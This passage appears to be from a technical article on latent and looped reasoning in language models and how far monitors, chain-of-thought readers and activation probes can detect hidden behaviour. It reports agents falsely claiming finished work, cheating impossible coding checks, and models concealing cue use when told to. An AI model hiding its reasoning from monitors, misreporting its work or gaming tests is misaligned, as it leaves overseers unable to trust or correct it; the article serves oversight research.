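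Neither Coconut nor CODI specifies which vector should represent which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that this can make training collapse. When they gave Coconut five latent thoughts, its accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical, and they mostly encoded numbers and had lost the operations, such as plus or minus, that connect them. SIM-CoT adds a second network, a decoder, which has to write out the k-th step of the solution, sₖ, from the k-th vector, zₖ, alone. The extra loss is

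L_step = − Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

Each vector then has to contain enough information to reconstruct its own step. The developers remove the decoder after training, so the finished model runs as fast as before. Wei and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8k with GPT-2:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.1% | 2.2 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.7% | 27.6 |
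| Coconut | 36.6% | 12.2 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 44.8% | 12.2 |
| CODI | 42.0% | 12.2 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 12.2 |

Latent reasoning looks weaker on a somewhat larger model. Ferreira and colleagues tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters and found that written reasoning solved 61.9% of GSM8k, compared with 55.5% for CODI and 56.1% for SIM-CoT. On commonsense questions, both latent methods beat written reasoning, but answering immediately did too, so their lead is not evidence that latent reasoning helped. All three methods also depend on written solutions during training, so developers would need another source of guidance to use them on problems without such solutions.

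### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes its vectors through some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the number of layers that a token passes through as

effective depth = L_fixed + T × L_loop

L_fixed is the number of layers used once, L_loop is the number of layers in the loop, and T is the number of passes. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking loops its entire stack of 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. A 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters has four fixed layers and four looped ones. Its operator can choose the number of passes when running it, and its effective depth varies accordingly, from 36 with 8 passes to 260 with 64.

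Looped transformers run the same layers more than once, which reduces the memory needed for weights but not the amount of computation. In a September 2026 article, the machine-learning researcher Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. It stores half as many layer weights as a model with 44 different layers, but needs about as much computation per token and as much space to cache intermediate results. Some looped models can also vary the number of passes from token to token, so that harder tokens get more computation.

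### What an observer could record

Ferreira and colleagues use a short problem to show the output of different designs. If John writes 20 pages a day, how long will he need to write three 400-page books? The table adds a looped model with four passes, on the assumption that its developers trained it to write its steps.

| Design | Text an observer could record | What else exists inside the model |
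|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | "3\*400=1200", "1200/20=60", "The answer is 60" | One pass of activations behind each token |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | "The answer is 60" | Six continuous thoughts, each a vector |
| Looped model, T = 4 | "3\*400=1200", "1200/20=60", "The answer is 60" | Four passes of activations behind each token |

The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. If the model answers 40, it may have counted two books instead of three (800 / 20 = 40) or misread the daily rate as 30 pages (1,200 / 30 = 40). A written step such as "2\*400=800" would point to the first mistake. Someone who sees only "The answer is 40" cannot tell which mistake the model made, and would have to run variations of the problem or try to interpret the vectors. The looped model writes as much as the explicit one here, but extra passes could let it compute the 1,200 internally and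 write only the division.

### Why developers want hidden computation

Speed is the most obvious reason to carry reasoning in hidden states. With GPT-2, Shen and colleagues measured 0.062 seconds per problem for CODI, which reasons in hidden states, compared with 0.17 seconds for a written chain of equations and 0.36 seconds for a chain in full sentences. Written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and an agent may produce a new chain before every tool call, so the time saved on each chain adds up over a long task.

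Hao and colleagues also argue that written reasoning allocates computation poorly, because most tokens in a chain of thought serve to make the text fluent, yet each takes about as much computation as the few that require real planning. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks, though this is weak evidence about a network that learned to reason from text.

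Continuous thoughts also have an advantage in training. Because they are vectors, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in one thought would have affected the final answer, and adjust that thought accordingly. It cannot do this when thoughts are written as tokens, because choosing a token is a discrete step. However, continuous thoughts have to be computed one after another, which makes training hard to parallelise.

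The main argument for looped models is that they make better use of the same resources. Raschka reports on SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and conventional models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. The study estimates that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error.

### Why long reasoning has to surface in an ordinary transformer

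An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, bases a safety argument on this limit. Information in a transformer can move up from one layer to the next, and each layer can also use what the model has already computed for earlier tokens. But a result from a high layer can return to a low layer only as a written token. If a task needs more dependent steps in a row than the layers can perform in one pass, some of the intermediate results have to go through the text.

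Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually read this text. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to reason, so they tend to use words in their ordinary meanings. If both claims hold, a model doing something difficult will leave a readable record of at least part of its reasoning. The claim about long reasoning follows from the architecture, but readability depends on training and could change even if the architecture doesn't.

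Even if both claims hold, the record may omit the part that matters, because the model might write down harmless steps and do the objectionable ones internally. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require long planning, but they leave open whether all of them do. The argument also gives little assurance that ordinary agent errors will be visible. An invoice agent can skip the bank check and pay a forged invoice without any long reasoning, so the omission need not appear in the text. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, which helps, but training can change this habit.

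Several developments could undermine the argument. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible, and with enough of it the text may drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding particular reasoning steps, as in process supervision, could teach a model to write steps that look good but no longer reflect how it reached the answer. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend ruling out process supervision, because they think it might also make models reason more safely. Training a model's final answers to please readers may also indirectly change the style of its reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

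A new architecture could remove the limit. Coconut does so by sending the last hidden state back to the model's first layer. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design published in August 2026, does so while still producing text. At every step, it combines the newly chosen token with the previous token's last hidden state and feeds both back in. An observer would see what looks like a normal chain of thought but couldn't read the additional reasoning carried in the hidden states.

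### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points that people can read, counting only steps that must happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs, then one.

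To calculate the depth, the researchers describe the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. They mark the readable points, such as input and output tokens, and look for the longest path that does not cross one. Strictly, the depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on circuit size to exclude a giant lookup table. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so they calculate an upper bound. Among the four Google Gemma 3 models they analysed, the bound rises from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

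How depth grows is more informative than any single depth. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each activation vector, N the number of tokens, and K the number of latent thoughts.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log N + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + N) × log D |
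| Latent reasoning | K × L × (log N + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory made of vectors | No limit |

A longer chain of thought barely increases the depth of computation an ordinary transformer can do between readable points, because every new token is a readable point. With latent reasoning, each extra thought adds the depth of another forward pass. A memory of stored vectors removes the limit on depth, because the model can read an old result, work on it further and save it again without producing anything readable. An agent that keeps its notes as text avoids this problem because the notes can be read. The encrypted item that Codex uses in place of a long conversation history could contain either text or stored vectors.

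How much of a model's reasoning is hidden depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* analyses a model that writes by refining a draft over as many as 48 steps. Its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the higher figure is a worst case.

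Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training. An intermediate state counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, and nobody has since added new symbols or vectors to the model's possible outputs or modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. Coconut's vectors don't count as readable under this rule, but a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning does. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback so that the rule can give an answer in advance. A low opaque serial depth score therefore does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

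For a standard transformer, they approximate the depth as

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Take a model with 48 layers, 2,048 values per vector and a maximum of 32,768 tokens. Each layer contributes 44 + 15 + 17 = 76, so the total is 3,648. Doubling the maximum length of the text adds only 48. Looping the whole stack four times raises the depth to 14,592, and 1,000 latent thoughts would raise it to about 3.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

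### How much models can do without writing

Depth limits what a model can do in one pass, but two models of the same depth can differ greatly in how well they use it. Researchers therefore also test models directly by requiring an immediate answer.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt tested how well models solve easy maths problems without written reasoning. He measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and he found that horizons were doubling about every nine months. At that rate, they would pass half an hour in a little over two years.

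Later results suggest faster growth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because the model did too well on the longer tasks for the test to measure it properly. Greenblatt used a different test, so the two figures do not form a single trend line. Subramani also found Astra much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering questions that combine several facts without writing out its reasoning.

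These results are consistent with the argument from serial reasoning, which implies only that *some* tasks are too long for a single pass. But the length at which a task requires written steps has increased, so a task that once required them may no longer do so, which leaves the same chain of thought monitor with less text to check. The tests are also narrow, since a short maths problem involves no tool calls or changing information, and an agent has to deal with both. Even if an agent reasons silently between tool calls, it still has to write the calls and read the results as text.

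### Whether looping is only extra depth

Raschka doubts that looping does much to hide reasoning. A model that runs 22 layers twice does the same kind of computation as one with 44 layers, and developers have long made models deeper. The looped model still writes its chain of thought one token at a time. Its chain may be shorter, but more capable models generally make fewer false starts and write less, with or without loops. Raschka would be concerned if looping led models to present misleading reasoning more often, but he sees no strong evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than conventional models of similar size or depth, although extra passes made some tasks harder to monitor when the models were told to hide their reasoning.

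Press reports have said that GPT-6 Astra uses looping, which OpenAI has not confirmed. After those reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Sheffield and colleagues agree that looping adds depth, but they see this as a problem because a deeper model can do more serial reasoning in its hidden states. Even a doubling may be a substantial change. Openly available models have become deeper only slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling depth through looping equals years of ordinary growth. Developers can also easily add more depth by raising the number of loops, T, without storing more weights.

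The two positions are compatible when the number of passes is small and fixed. Running a stack twice gives a model about as much room for hidden reasoning as doubling its layers would, and observers can still read a token after every second pass. Coconut is different because each thought adds to the computation that happens without visible text. A looped model that made hundreds of passes per token would be closer to Coconut than to an ordinary transformer, even though it still wrote text.

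How long a looped model's hidden reasoning can run also depends on how the model stores intermediate results. Normally, each pass has its own cache, so the first pass for a new token can use only first-pass results from earlier tokens. If all passes share one cache, the first pass for a new token can use last-pass results from the previous token. Hidden reasoning can then continue from token to token, and its possible length grows with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache to save memory, but released the version with separate caches because it performed better.

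## Whether errors are harder to detect when the reasoning is hidden

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's trace or activations to detect a given behaviour, such as paying an invoice without checking the account. Monitorability is how well the monitor can detect that behaviour from what it can see. When an agent's reasoning is hidden, the monitor loses one source of evidence, but it may still have the agent's actions, final answer or activations. Three studies measure how much this loss affects detection, and each hides the reasoning in a different way.

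### How to score a monitor

To test a monitor, researchers have to know whether the behaviour it is meant to detect occurred. This is difficult for a behaviour like "a hint influenced the answer", because nobody can observe influence directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, uses three kinds of test to get around this problem.

Intervention tests compare a model's answers with and without a change to its input. In one test, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, with and without the patient's own guess. If the answers shift towards the guess, the guess must have influenced the model, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

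Process tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. Experts listed the theorems that each solution requires. A model that gets a hard-to-guess answer right has almost certainly used one of these solutions, so the monitor has to find it in the model's reasoning.

In outcome-property tests, the result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes every check, the model must have cheated. Another test of this kind gives the agent tools that don't work and measures whether it admits that it could not do the job.

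The main score multiplies two rates:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that contain the behaviour, and the true-negative rate is how often it passes runs that don't. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 bad payments and passes 900 of 1,000 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

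Unlike accuracy, this score does not change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so researchers can use it to compare models. But it doesn't measure how useful the alarms will be to an operator. If 50 of 10,000 payments are bad, the same monitor catches 40 of them and raises 995 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms are false.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that, without a hint, guesses at random among four options and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the suggestion in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% or more of them scores 1 for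 sensitivity, and one that flags 60% scores 0.85.

The model followed the hint in 80/85 (94%) of those answers, so a monitor can get a perfect score while missing some of them. Whether these are real misses depends on what "caused" means. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention only if it would not have happened otherwise. By that definition, the hint caused only 71% of those answers, because a quarter of the answers that followed the hint would have matched it by chance.

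Chance can also distort the score. When a hint has no effect, about half of the questions will still seem to show a positive effect in a small sample. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore split the runs for each question into two groups, using one to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other to calculate the score. In their earlier results, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. After the correction, too few questions showed a real effect to support any score on that test.

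### What a monitor loses when it sees only actions

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone (including the results of tool calls), or everything. In almost every setting, the monitor did much better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions and answer alone. It usually did best with everything. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), giving a monitor more time to think also helps more when it can read the chain of thought.

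There were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative chain of thought of the models compared, but its actions were relatively informative. In a few cases during training, text in an agent's final response misled the monitors, so showing a monitor more does not always help. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have interpreted the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily.

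Some failures went undetected even when the reasoning was visible. In the tests with broken tools, some agents falsely reported that they had done the task, and their reasoning showed no sign of this. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie is simple and probably requires no written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even on tasks where the model needs written reasoning to reach its answer.

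A monitor can sometimes recover missing information by asking for it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. This improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote while considering the question. Monitors that saw only the model's reply improved less, so a customer who can question an agent but cannot read its reasoning would gain less from this method.

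### Longer reasoning and what it costs

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Those with short chains of thought were hard to monitor, and Guan and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably oversee future systems under those conditions. A developer who wants readable reasoning therefore has to make the model write a fair amount of it.

One way to make a model easier to monitor is to use a smaller one and let it reason for longer. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can take place in its activations rather than in its written reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about a hundred and compared them at different levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor.

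The smaller model needs more computation for each answer. Using that computation for longer reasoning by the larger model instead would make the result slightly more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax". The comparison did not include the extra waiting time, which would matter little for invoices processed overnight but a lot for a customer waiting in a chat. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

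In two large reinforcement-learning runs reported in 2025, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, with a dip in the middle of one run. It largely followed the length of the reasoning. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

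The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest problems that models solved without writing would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 before GPT-6 Astra.

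### The same questions with written, hidden and no reasoning

OpenAI withheld the text from its monitors, but the agents still reasoned in words. Ferreira and colleagues changed the reasoning itself, comparing four versions of their small Llama model: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its steps, and the two latent versions, CODI and SIM-CoT.

The monitor had to detect whether a model relied on a hint, which was a remark from the user suggesting an answer. The team gave each model every question twice, once with the hint and once without. A model relied on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without it.

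The suggested answer was always correct, so a model that gave the same answer could have copied it or solved the problem. A wrong suggestion would have made the monitor's job too easy, because a model that gives the same unusual wrong answer has almost certainly copied it.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8k, the set of grade-school maths problems, and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

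| Model | GSM8k, no hint | GSM8k, hint | ECQA, no hint | ECQA, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 25.5% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 86.4% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

On GSM8k, three of the four models did worse when the prompt contained the correct answer as a hint. Hint detection can't be tested on models that don't use hints, so the researchers trained all four to rely on them. Afterwards, each model answered at least 93% of hinted questions correctly, and its accuracy without hints hardly changed. The researchers also saved intermediate versions of each model, which relied on hints to different degrees.

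Ferreira and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a random run that relied on the hint than to a random run that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They trained the monitors in the next table on labelled examples from GSM8k or ECQA, then also tested them on a related set of questions (SVAMP for maths and SIQA for commonsense). Some monitors were language models that read text, and others were probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. The GSM8k and ECQA figures are calculated from the scores on the related sets and the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

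| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immediate answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Vectors translated into words, and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
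| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors translated into words, and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8k, observers who saw only a model's normal output detected reliance on hints better when the model wrote out its reasoning (0.92) than when it used CODI, which reasons in vectors (0.81). Observers who could also read the activations did almost as well with CODI (0.90). On ECQA, written reasoning gave observers who saw only the output no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the model reasons in words or vectors.

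The difference between the two tasks comes from what the models write when they copy the suggested answer. In maths, the copied answer often contradicts the working. For example, one model's last calculation gives 80, but it answers 60. The researchers found such a mismatch in 79% of the GSM8k runs that relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On ECQA, where they looked for answers that the reasoning never mentions, the rates were 26% and 7%. ECQA's commonsense questions allow many plausible arguments, so a model can easily write one that supports the suggested answer. To check this explanation, the team created mismatches in hint-reliant ECQA runs by replacing the reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

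Even monitors that saw no reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on GSM8k. They could read the question, so they may have learned which problems the model usually gets wrong. A correct answer to one of those problems suggests that the model used the hint. The scores in the table may therefore partly reflect how well the monitors judge a question's difficulty.

The probes did worse on the commonsense set that was new to them. The probe for CODI fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and the one for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing. SIM-CoT's own decoder, which turns its vectors into sentences, helped little on commonsense questions. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house".

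### Adding loops to the same model

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra passes make a looped model's written reasoning less informative. They ran two Ouro models (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters) at the usual four passes per token and at six and eight. The weights and questions stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of extra passes better than comparing different models would.

Each of the eight tasks contained a planted cue. In five, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was information the model was supposed to use, such as a user's preference or new evidence in a legal case. A monitor then judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged using the cue.

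Wang and colleagues adjust for chance the same way Guan and colleagues do in intervention tests. They divide the share of successful runs that the monitor flags by the minimum share that the cue must account for, and cap the result at 100%. Their score leaves out false alarms, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's. The table gives the smaller model's scores.

| Task | Ordinary prompt, 4 passes | Ordinary prompt, 8 passes | Told not to mention the cue, 4 passes | Told not to mention the cue, 8 passes |
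|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.3% | 64.6% | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 49.5% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 70.5% | 63.5% | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Health | 36.1% | 58.8% | 39.4% | 59.3% |
| Safety | 38.0% | 30.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Law | 99.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Knowledge | 99.5% | 99.5% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Preference | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

More passes clearly reduced monitorability in logic, science and engineering, especially when the model was told not to mention the cue. In the three tasks where the model was supposed to use the cue, its output nearly always acknowledged this, regardless of the number of passes. In health, the score rose. When told not to mention the cue, the larger model showed a smaller drop in logic, from 73.6% to 57.9%, though its score was 79.3% with six passes, so the decline was not steady. With ordinary prompts, its average across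 all tasks hardly changed.

The drops in monitorability had no simple explanation. With more passes, the models did not consistently write less, and their accuracy held up on most tasks. Changes in length and accuracy were not significantly correlated with the change in monitorability. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, a model with four passes often openly worked towards the user's guess. With more passes, it was more likely to treat the guess as a check on its own work or not mention it.

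Monitoring could decline much more when the monitor saw only the final answer. With ordinary prompts, the smaller model's score then fell from 46.2% to 2.6% on the preference task and from 93.5% to 31.8% on the law task. The reasoning still mentioned the cue in nearly every case, but in some examples the final answer had shrunk from a short explanation to a single letter. The larger model did not show this pattern. For the smaller model, the extra passes did little harm to monitoring on these tasks unless the reasoning was also hidden.

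Some of the differences may be noise. The logic task has only 50 questions, with four runs each, and the comparison uses only the questions on which the cue seemed to help at every depth. Guan and colleagues, who introduced the correction for chance effects, had 30 runs per question with the hint and 30 without. Six and eight passes also exceed Ouro's default, and a model built to use eight might write differently.

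Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, with six conventional models of similar size or depth. With ordinary prompts, the looped model averaged 81% and the others averaged between 66% and 77%. The models also differ in training data and ability, so the result does not show that looping improves monitorability, but it is evidence against the idea that every looped model must be hard to monitor. However, a September 2026 post by Kuhn and co-authors reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

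### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they hide different things. OpenAI withheld the text from the monitor while the agent kept reasoning in words. A company that buys an agent but never receives its chain of thought is in the same position as that monitor. Guan and colleagues also treat this setup as a rough guide to how well monitoring would work if models stopped reasoning in text, but their monitors in that comparison had no activations to read. Ferreira and colleagues removed the text from the model and gave some monitors its activations instead, which made up for much of the loss. The looped models still wrote text, so a monitor lost only what they no longer wrote.

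A general language model can read a chain of thought without special training. In Ferreira and colleagues' maths test, an untrained monitor scored 0.88 on written reasoning, close to the best trained one. The maths probes, by contrast, learned from about 1,500 examples, labelled by running the model with and without the hint. An operator can build such a dataset only for a behaviour that someone has already thought of.

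This seriously limits the use of probes as a replacement for readable reasoning. A clerk who reads the invoice agent's reasoning might notice that it accepted an email as proof of a new bank account, even if nobody had listed that as a risk. A probe trained to detect hint reliance would not detect this. The result that hidden reasoning is "not necessarily less monitorable" therefore applies to known behaviours with labelled examples, and does not show how people would discover new ones.

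### What short tests leave open about long agent runs

Most of these hint tests measure whether a monitor can detect what influenced an answer, not whether it can detect errors. When the hint is the correct answer, the monitor is supposed to flag runs in which the model got the question right. Detecting the influence is still useful for explaining failures. OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks and broken tools come closer to real failures.

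A planted hint can also make detection look easier than it is. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes on a tiny looped model whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. The probes scored a perfect 1.0 at every loop depth, but so did control probes that saw only the input. The probes could therefore succeed by detecting the leak, without picking up anything about the model's reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem because every run their monitors judge contains a hint. But their monitors still have a known influence to look for, while someone investigating a bad payment may have to search hundreds of emails and documents.

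The models that hid some of their computation were small, and their tasks were short. The written solutions in Ferreira and colleagues' test sets average about three steps for maths and two for commonsense. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks because they were too hard for the available looped models. OpenAI tested agents with tools, but those agents wrote out their reasoning. None of the three studies ran a latent-reasoning or looped model as an agent, so the most important comparison for agents is still missing.

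Long runs are harder for monitors too. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

A longer run contains more actions, and some errors, such as a skipped bank check, show up in an agent's actions whether or not its reasoning is visible. But if an agent paying an invoice looks up the bank details, sees that they don't match and decides without good grounds that an email explains the difference, its tool calls will look the same as those of an agent that had good grounds for paying. A monitor could distinguish the two only from the reasoning or, if someone had trained a suitable probe, from the activations.

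## Reading hidden states with probes and decoders

A company whose invoice agent reasons in vectors can still record those vectors if it runs the model itself, but it then has to turn thousands of numbers into something a person can act on. A probe gives a score for one property, and the logit lens gives a list of likely words. A trained decoder produces whole sentences, which are easier to read than the other two outputs but harder to check.

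### Training a linear probe

Suppose the company wants a warning whenever the agent is about to pay an account that differs from the one on file. Its engineers run the agent on several thousand past invoices and save the activation vector h from one layer of the network, just before each payment call. They label each case 1 if the accounts differed and 0 if they matched. Then they fit a weight for every number in the vector, plus a constant b, so that the formula

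p = σ(w · h + b)

gives values near 1 for the mismatches and near 0 for the rest. The term w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a vector (0.5, −1, 2), weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −1, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1 = 1, so p is 0.73. Finally, the engineers choose a threshold using cases that played no part in the fitting, and the system raises an alarm whenever p exceeds it.

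The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model given the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

However, probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which matters for agents because their histories keep growing. A basic probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a brief signal. If 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and all others score −1, the average is 2 in a 40-token text but −0.88 in a 1,000-token text. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the average.

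### False alarms when failures are rare

When bad payments are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones for a probe just as they do for a monitor that reads text. If a share r of payments is bad, and the probe flags a share t of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, and the probe flags 90% of bad payments and 5% of good ones. In 100,000 payments, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold might flag 70% of bad payments and 0.1% of good ones. About 41% of the alarms would then be correct, but the probe would miss 30 bad payments instead of 10.

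A second check can ease this trade-off. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent the cases in between to a language model. The language model read about 8% of inputs, and the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

With enough training data, a probe can also outperform a text monitor on agent traces. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores every token and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of text, compared with 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The team had calibrated the alarms to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate set.

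The probe needed more than a million labelled chunks, and a language model produced the labels by reading the traces. The same procedure labelled the test data, which probably favoured the probe. The procedure also left uncertain chunks unlabelled, so the scores cover only the clearer cases.

### Predicting tool calls before they happen

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays used probes to study an agent's choice of whether to use a tool. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on recorded multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. Before each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool. For steps that did, a second probe predicted the call's risk: low for lookups, medium for limited changes such as writing a file, and high for actions such as logging in, sending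 messages or running commands.

Tatsat and Shater passed the raw activations through a sparse autoencoder before giving them to the probes. This is a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active "features". Researchers can label many features by looking at the texts that activate them most, so an auditor can see what contributed to a warning. The table compares these probes with simpler ones trained on raw activations, and with always guessing the most common answer. The guessing figures are calculated from the paper's counts, and the raw-activation probes ran on a slightly different set of steps.

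| Prediction | Method | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | Always "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| | Probe on features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| | Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the call? | Always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
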